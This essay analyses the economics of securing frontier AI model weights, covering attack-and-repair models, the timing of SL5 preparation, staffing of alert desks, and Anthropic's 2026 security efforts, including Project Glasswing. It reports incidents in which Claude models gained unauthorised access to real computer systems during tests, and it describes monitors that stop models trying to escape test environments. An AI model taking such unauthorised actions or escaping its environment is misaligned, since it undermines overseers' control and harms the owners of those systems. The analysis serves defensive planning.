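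### Repairing the weakest point after each attack

Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and can block each one for a known price. The attacker always uses the cheapest route still open, and attacks only if it is profitable. The attacker knows what every route costs, but the defender has only an estimate, so the route the defender believes is weakest may not be.

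The defender's best strategy depends on whether it can fix weaknesses after an attack. In the static version of the game, it must build all its defences at the start. The dynamic version runs in rounds, so the defender can repair whatever the attacker has just exploited. "Uncertainty" below means the spread of the true attack costs around the defender's estimates.

| Uncertainty | Defences, static | Rounds with an attack, static | Initial defences, dynamic | Rounds with an attack, dynamic |
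|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 per cent | 11 | 0 per cent |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 per cent | 9 | 6.1 per cent |
| 4 | 0 | 100 per cent | 7 | 15.7 per cent |
| 8 | 0 | 100 per cent | 3 | 32.7 per cent |

A defender that has only one chance to choose its defences, and little idea where the weak point lies, does best to spend nothing on them, because it would probably protect the wrong place. A defender that can make repairs starts with fewer defences as uncertainty grows, then adds more where attacks reveal weak points. At an uncertainty of 1, it suffers more attacks than the defender with one chance, but its return on security spending is 53 per cent, compared with 31 per cent. On this view, a company that has been breached may still have spent its money sensibly.

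Payment cards followed this pattern. When British banks began to require PINs in shops, fraud in shops fell, and fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks had expected some of this shift but not its speed, and many later introduced card readers for online payments. Böhme and Moore add, however, that when security requires a large upfront investment, the dynamic defender should build more in advance, at least at moderate uncertainty. They also note that the model counts only the defender's own costs, so a sensible policy for the company can still be a bad one for the public.

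### When one theft can't be undone

Both arguments depend on losses being small and repeated. In the consultants example, a month's delay costs at most $200,000. If there were also a 2 per cent chance, in that first month, of a single $10 million loss that the consultants would have prevented, waiting would cost another $200,000 on average. That is more than the $160,000 gained by waiting, so the company should hire them at once.

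The example developer's position is closer to this second case. Suppose a $1 billion programme has an even chance of proving unnecessary. Waiting a year to find out saves $500 million on average. With $10 billion at stake, the delay is a mistake if it raises the chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points. With $30 billion at stake, that threshold falls to 1.7 points.

Waiting may not even give the developer the information it needs. The consultants' client learns its true losses after a month, but a developer won't notice a competent spy, and could mistake the apparent lack of spying for evidence that it doesn't need protection.

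The defender in Böhme and Moore's model can learn from successful attacks because each one does little damage. An attack costs it $25,000 and its asset is worth $1 million, so 40 attacks would have to succeed before the losses matched the asset's value. With model weights, the first successful attack takes the asset that the defences were meant to protect. The developer can then close the route the attacker used, but that protects only later models.

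A stolen model loses commercial value as it ages, and the next one is still worth protecting, but the thief keeps a working copy that nobody can recall. Encryption doesn't fully solve this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. A developer that delays stronger encryption can therefore lose a secret years before anyone reads it.

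Waiting for an attack and then repairing the weakness still makes sense for some of a developer's problems. When a customer finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can usually block it within days, and most single incidents do limited harm. For theft, a developer can learn much of what an attack would reveal without suffering one, by hiring testers to find the weakest route or by learning from a breach at a competitor. This gives developers a good reason to share details of attacks, though they may be slow to do so because they compete so closely.

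### The SL5 Task Force's timetable

If waiting is dangerous and building everything now is expensive, the remaining option is to pay for a faster start. The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, follows this strategy. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it aims to enable frontier developers to reach SL5, the level meant to hold off the most capable states, by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gave an earlier target of three to six months.

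Lower levels of protection hardly need this treatment. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, which RAND expects a company to be able to put in place, step by step, within six to 12 months. SL5 depends on buildings, chips and trained organisations that take years to create. Nevo wrote in 2025 that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it.

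Nevo also recommends having the security tools ready without necessarily using them, since readiness does not in itself slow research. The small pilot facilities in the same proposal could also house a model in an emergency if it proves dangerous only after training. IAPS's *After Mythos* similarly proposes a small pilot for running models securely, partly to find out what advanced security costs. Such a pilot is worth paying for even if it shows that the full version is too expensive, because the developer learns this before committing billions.

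Developers don't have to prepare everything at once. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies concentrate on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that lets AI do the rest. Pouring concrete and negotiating with a chip maker probably belong in the first group. Rewriting software to remove its flaws could become much cheaper within a year or two, so a developer has some reason to delay part of it.

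The timetable may still be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 is mainly useful for protecting a company close to automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The task force thinks that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after that point. If automated research came in mid-2028 and the industry was ready only at the end of 2029, activation would finish in mid-2030, after two years of exposure. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it in December 2026, so neither has much time to spare.

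### Preparing, waiting or building at once

We can work out the value of this option for the example developer, again using invented figures. Preparing for the highest level of security costs $0.4 billion now. Activating it later costs another $3 billion and takes six months. If the company has prepared nothing when the need arises, a rushed programme costs $6 billion and takes three years. Each year it needs the protection but lacks it adds $1 billion in expected losses. The company can also build everything now for $3.4 billion.

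Let p be the chance that it will need this level of protection. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

- waiting: p × (6 + 3 × 1), or 9p;
- preparing: 0.4 + p × (3 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.4 + 3.5p;
- building at once: 3.4.

Preparing costs less than waiting when the chance of need, p, is above 7.3 per cent (5.5p > 0.4). Building at once costs less than preparing only when p is above 86 per cent (3.5p > 3).

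| Chance of need | Waiting | Preparing | Building at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $0.45 billion | $0.58 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 20 per cent | $1.80 billion | $1.10 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 50 per cent | $4.50 billion | $2.15 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 90 per cent | $8.10 billion | $3.55 billion | $3.4 billion |

The range from 7.3 to 86 per cent is so wide that a manager who puts the chance at 15 per cent and one who puts it at 70 should both vote to prepare. The regret rule, which ignores p, also favours preparing, which has a highest regret of $0.5 billion, compared with $3.4 billion for building at once and $5.6 billion for waiting. Wald's rule favours building at once, because that costs $3.4 billion, while preparing costs $3.9 billion if the developer then needs the protection.

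The result holds up fairly well when the inputs change:

| Change | Preparing beats waiting above | Building at once beats preparing above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Preparation costs $1 billion, and building at once $4 billion | 18 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Activation takes two years | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Exposure costs $3 billion a year | 3.8 per cent | 67 per cent |

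Slower research strengthens the case for preparing, because building at once puts researchers under the strict rules before anyone knows that the rules are necessary. If this early slowdown costs more than $0.5 billion, building at once is more expensive than preparing even when the need is certain.

Preparing early is also easier to justify when part of the spending is useful anyway. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require any policy to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger it addresses proves unlikely. Suppose $0.3 billion of the developer's $0.4 billion would pay for itself anyway by keeping out criminals. Then only the remaining $0.1 billion depends on the chance that the preparation will be needed, and preparing beats waiting if that chance is above 1.8 per cent.

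The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a company will use the option it has prepared, since an unused option is worthless. Activation will still cost $3 billion and slow research, while competitors may carry on as before. For that reason, AI Lab Watch thinks strong security requires coordination. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would make a company more likely to use what it has prepared, and would also raise p.

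If a company is willing to act but takes a year to recognise the need, preparing costs another $1 billion in expected losses when the need is real. Building at once then becomes the better choice when the probability of need is above 67 per cent, instead of 86. A company that sees the need coming six months ahead can finish activation in time and avoid the exposure completely.

It therefore helps to write down in advance what would trigger activation, while nobody is under pressure to explain the evidence away. The trigger could be a model that does most of the company's research, or a change in the scenario weights. In their June 2026 warning, the Five Eyes agencies also predicted that advanced AI hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year, CyberScoop reported. If such news moved the developer's weights from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 10, 30 and 60, the heavy plan would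 have a lower expected cost than the medium plan, at $5.06 billion against $5.36 billion. Weights can move that far in a few months, and a developer that starts construction only then will be about three years late.

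## How many people and how much response capacity

The people who will carry out a security plan have to be trained before an attack starts. Protective capacity is the amount of security work an organisation can do in a given time, such as reviewing access requests, investigating warnings, repairing flaws and responding to break-ins. A developer needs to estimate both the average load, which is the work that arrives in an ordinary week, and the peak load, which is the work that arrives during the attack in its adversary scenario. A team sized for the average load will fall behind during an attack, when delays do the most damage.

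### Staffing the alert desk

Suppose the example developer's monitoring software raises 50 alerts an hour and an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate each one (these figures are also invented). That makes 1,000 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 16.7 analysts busy without a break.

Alerts arrive unevenly, so the desk needs spare capacity. If the developer wants its analysts busy 85 per cent of the time, it needs 16.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 20, on duty. Staffing each seat day and night takes about five people, as with the guarded posts in the secured hall, so the desk employs about 100 people and costs $50 million a year.

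An attack that triples the alerts to 150 an hour would keep 50 analysts fully busy, so the desk needs more than 50 on duty to keep up. The usual 20 can clear only 60 alerts an hour, so the backlog grows by 90 an hour. After eight hours, 720 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 hours for an analyst. In that time, a thief could copy 2,000 gigabytes of weights at about 370 megabits per second, which is slower than many office internet connections. If the attack ends then, the 20 analysts can clear only ten more alerts an hour than arrive, so they need another three days to catch up.

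### How long an alert waits

The Erlang C formula gives the average wait for a team of any size. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed it in the 1910s for telephone exchanges, and call centres still use it. Let a be the load (16.7 analysts' worth of work), c the number of analysts on duty and s the time each alert takes. The chance that an alert has to wait is

C = X ÷ (X + Y),

where X = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!.

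The average wait, counting alerts that don't wait at all, is C × s ÷ (c − a).

| Analysts on duty | Chance of waiting | Average wait | People employed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91 per cent | 54 minutes | 85 | $42.5 million |
| 18 | 67 per cent | 10 minutes | 90 | $45 million |
| 20 | 34 per cent | 2 minutes | 100 | $50 million |
| 22 | 15 per cent | 35 seconds | 110 | $55 million |

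Going from 17 to 20 analysts on duty costs $7.5 million a year and cuts the average wait from 54 minutes to two minutes. With 20 on duty, about 6 per cent of alerts still wait more than ten minutes. Going from 20 to 22 costs another $5 million a year and shortens the average wait by less than a minute and a half.

At the attack load of 150 alerts an hour, alerts would wait an average of 17 minutes with 51 analysts and a minute and a half with 55. A team of 55 would be busy 91 per cent of the time but would still respond faster than the usual team of 20 does on a normal day, because a large team handles uneven arrivals better than a small one.

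The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, that any analyst can handle any alert and that the load stays steady. But one break-in can set off hundreds of related alerts within minutes, and some of them take hours to investigate. An intruder can also trigger false alarms to keep analysts busy. Waits during an attack would probably be longer than the formula predicts, so 55 is a minimum.

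### Ways to meet the peak

Staffing 55 seats all year would take 275 people and cost $137.5 million, $87.5 million more than the normal desk. If attacks produce the peak load for a total of ten days a year, the people in the extra 35 seats would do only 8,400 hours of useful work, worth $2.1 million at the example developer's rate of $250 an hour. The developer could get that work done more cheaply in several ways.

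| Method | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | $87.5 million | Idle most of the year |
| Trained reserve from other teams | $4.5 million | Takes hours to assemble |
| Outside security firm | $7.2 million | May be busy with other clients |
| Automated sorting | Mostly computing | Can discard a real alert |
| Shutting down a tenth of computing | $55 million | Stops research or service |

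The reserve has 120 engineers who each train for 80 hours a year. This training costs $2.4 million, on top of the $2.1 million for their work in an attack. If they take four hours to assemble, 360 alerts will already be waiting. A team of 55 can clear only 15 more alerts an hour than arrive, so it would need another day to catch up, while a team of 70 would need six hours. The developer should therefore call in more people at the start than the steady load requires.

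The outside firm's price assumes a $3 million retainer and $500 an hour. Its staff would need access to sensitive systems during an attack, which adds to the number of insiders who could steal something. If a wave of attacks hit the whole industry, the firm's other clients would need its help at the same time.

Automated sorting would have to close two-thirds of the alerts for the usual 20 analysts to keep up. Ten days at the peak produce 36,000 alerts. If 1 per cent are real and the software wrongly closes 5 per cent of those, it discards 18 real alerts, any of which could be the theft.

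Shutting systems down reduces the responders' workload and takes away the attacker's target. A ten-day shutdown is expensive, but shutting down a tenth of the computing for the four hours needed to assemble the reserve would cost only about $0.9 million. For the example developer, a reserve and a short shutdown look like the best combination, as long as someone with the authority to order the shutdown is on duty at all hours.

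Developers already use pauses this way. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

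### Anthropic's 5 to 10 per cent

For comparison, Anthropic expected in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that its ASL-3 security standard would require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". Version 2.0, from October 2024, had the same wording. For the example developer, this means 200 to 400 people, costing $100 million to $200 million a year.

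Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in mid-November, no longer includes the estimate or any other staffing share. Anthropic said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the old estimate remains a reasonable guide to what that level of security takes. But the estimate was a forecast of what the standard would need, and it doesn't show how many security staff Anthropic had. The old policy also left "security-adjacent" undefined, so a company could stretch the term to cover many ordinary engineers.

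The example developer's estimates suggest that the range is plausible for ASL-3 but too low for SL5. The alert desk needs 100 people, and checking access requests takes another 100. That makes 200, the bottom of the range, before the company has hired anyone to build or test defences. A literal reading of the draft SL5 standard would require another 160 people as escorts, bringing the total to 360, close to the top of the range.

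A percentage of staff is also a crude basis for a budget, because much of the work depends on how many systems a company runs. If the example developer doubled its computing without hiring anyone, 5 to 10 per cent would still mean 200 to 400 people, even though they would have far more to watch.

Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to run emergency exercises for a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak. The governance commitments in version 3.4 don't mention these exercises. Anthropic may still hold them, but the change makes its response capacity harder to judge from outside.

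### The 150 engineers moved in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

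The move predated the July incidents, although Anthropic disclosed it while explaining them. The company had concluded in the spring that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running AI agents on a scale that its older monitoring methods couldn't handle.

If the example developer moved 150 engineers off new features for three months, their salaries would come to about $19 million. The developer would also lose whatever those features would have earned.

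A temporary move like this can reduce the permanent workload. Anthropic used the time to cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retire old shared systems. If similar changes removed a third of the example developer's alerts, the desk would need 14 analysts on duty instead of 20. The developer would then need 30 fewer staff, saving $15 million a year and recovering the engineers' salaries in about 15 months.

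Mathur reported a further move of more than 100 employees in November, so the spring effort did not end the need for extra people.

### Why headcount is a weak measure of protection

The July incidents happened in evaluations, which Anthropic says the spring effort missed, especially those run by outside organisations. The tests relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment, and a mistake in one outside organisation's setup had left internet access open. Another 150 engineers strengthening the company's own clusters could not have closed that gap.

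Small changes in the work can also matter more than the number of people. The example developer's 100 analysts keep the average wait to two minutes when each alert takes 20 minutes to handle. If alerts become more complicated and take 30 minutes, there is enough work to occupy 25 analysts at once. The 20 on duty at any time can't keep up, and the backlog grows without limit.

Headcount measures how many people a company assigns to security, not how well its protections work. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers set measurable indicators of how well their protections work, and decide in advance what level each indicator must reach as a model becomes more dangerous. They scored 12 company safety frameworks, and the median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes these indicators, was 17 per cent.

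For an alert desk, useful indicators include the time from an alert to a decision, the share of staged break-ins that analysts catch, and the age of the oldest serious flaw that hasn't been fixed. The developer should measure these during an exercise at peak load, because a desk that normally answers in two minutes may be 12 hours behind during an attack.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

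AI has changed which part of security work needs the most people. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

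Repairs have not kept pace, especially in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic tracks this part of the work on a public dashboard. The May totals for reports and repairs below come from the copy of the dashboard quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November totals come from Anthropic (2026).

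| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and repaired about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived.

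Confirming the flaws is also slow. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94 per cent of those real. Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. It has sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at their request. This gets reports out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers, some of whom had already asked the company to slow down.

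Outsiders have questioned the figures. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its data. Almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard, which listed 421 repairs, with Anthropic's detailed ledger, which listed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

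Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, so the number of repairs is probably too low. Some reports were duplicates, and Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after removing them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Neither problem looks large enough to close the gap between 149 reports and 23 repairs a week.

Garrity's finding on severity matters more for staffing. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. A security team that treated every flaw Claude rated high or critical as urgent would spend much of its emergency capacity on flaws that could wait.

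Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies controlling the code they were fixing, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla also found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

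A frontier developer can repair its own code quickly if it assigns enough engineers, as Anthropic did with its 18,000 internal issues. But it also runs open-source software, and when that software has a flaw, the developer has to wait for the maintainers, write its own repair or isolate the affected system. Its budget should include staff to write repairs and isolate systems, because an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws.

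### Will AI make security staff cheaper to scale?

If AI does most of the work on each alert or flaw, a developer can handle more of them without hiring. The number of people needed depends on the number of alerts and flaws multiplied by the human time each one takes, and AI changes both.

The table applies this to the alert desk, assuming that AI does 80 per cent of each investigation and an analyst spends four minutes checking the result.

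| Case | Alerts an hour | Analyst's time per alert | Analysts on duty | Yearly staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 20 minutes | 20 | $50 million |
| AI does 80 per cent | 50 | 4 minutes | 5 | $12.5 million |
| The same, with five times the alerts | 250 | 4 minutes | 20 | $50 million |
| The same, with ten times the alerts | 500 | 4 minutes | 40 | $100 million |

AI cuts the staff cost by three-quarters if the number of alerts stays the same. If alerts increase fivefold, the saving disappears, and if they increase tenfold, the desk costs twice as much as it did without AI. The table doesn't include the cost of the AI's computing.

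Increases of this size are plausible. Glasswing partners' rate of finding flaws rose more than tenfold, and attackers can use AI to launch more attacks. A developer's own AI agents also create work, because someone has to monitor them and investigate when they do something unexpected.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it checked the environments in which it trains its models. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its systems could vet them. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide whether each flag was correct, and problems began to arise faster than the company could fix them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

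The company's newer monitoring needs less immediate human attention. When its software detects a model trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, so a delay in human review doesn't give the model more time to do harm. The same approach could work against some intruders, and it would reduce the number of analysts a developer needs at times of peak demand. Its main drawback is that it interrupts some legitimate work by mistake.

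Repair work may also become cheaper once developers have dealt with the flaws already in their software. If the example developer had 20,000 old flaws that each took ten hours to confirm and fix, the work would take 200,000 hours, or about 114 people for a year, and cost $57 million. AI that halved the time would halve the cost. The company could then use AI to catch new flaws before the code went into use. Anthropic expects this approach to make software much more secure, but only after a risky period in which people find flaws quickly but repair them slowly.

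The 2026 evidence fits that expectation. Anthropic had some of the best tools available and still moved staff into security and related work at least twice that year. A developer planning for 2027 should therefore not count on a smaller security staff. The example developer could keep its 100 analysts, treat the $57 million repair job as temporary, and reduce the number of analysts only after AI has lowered total human work hours for several months, including during a full-scale exercise.
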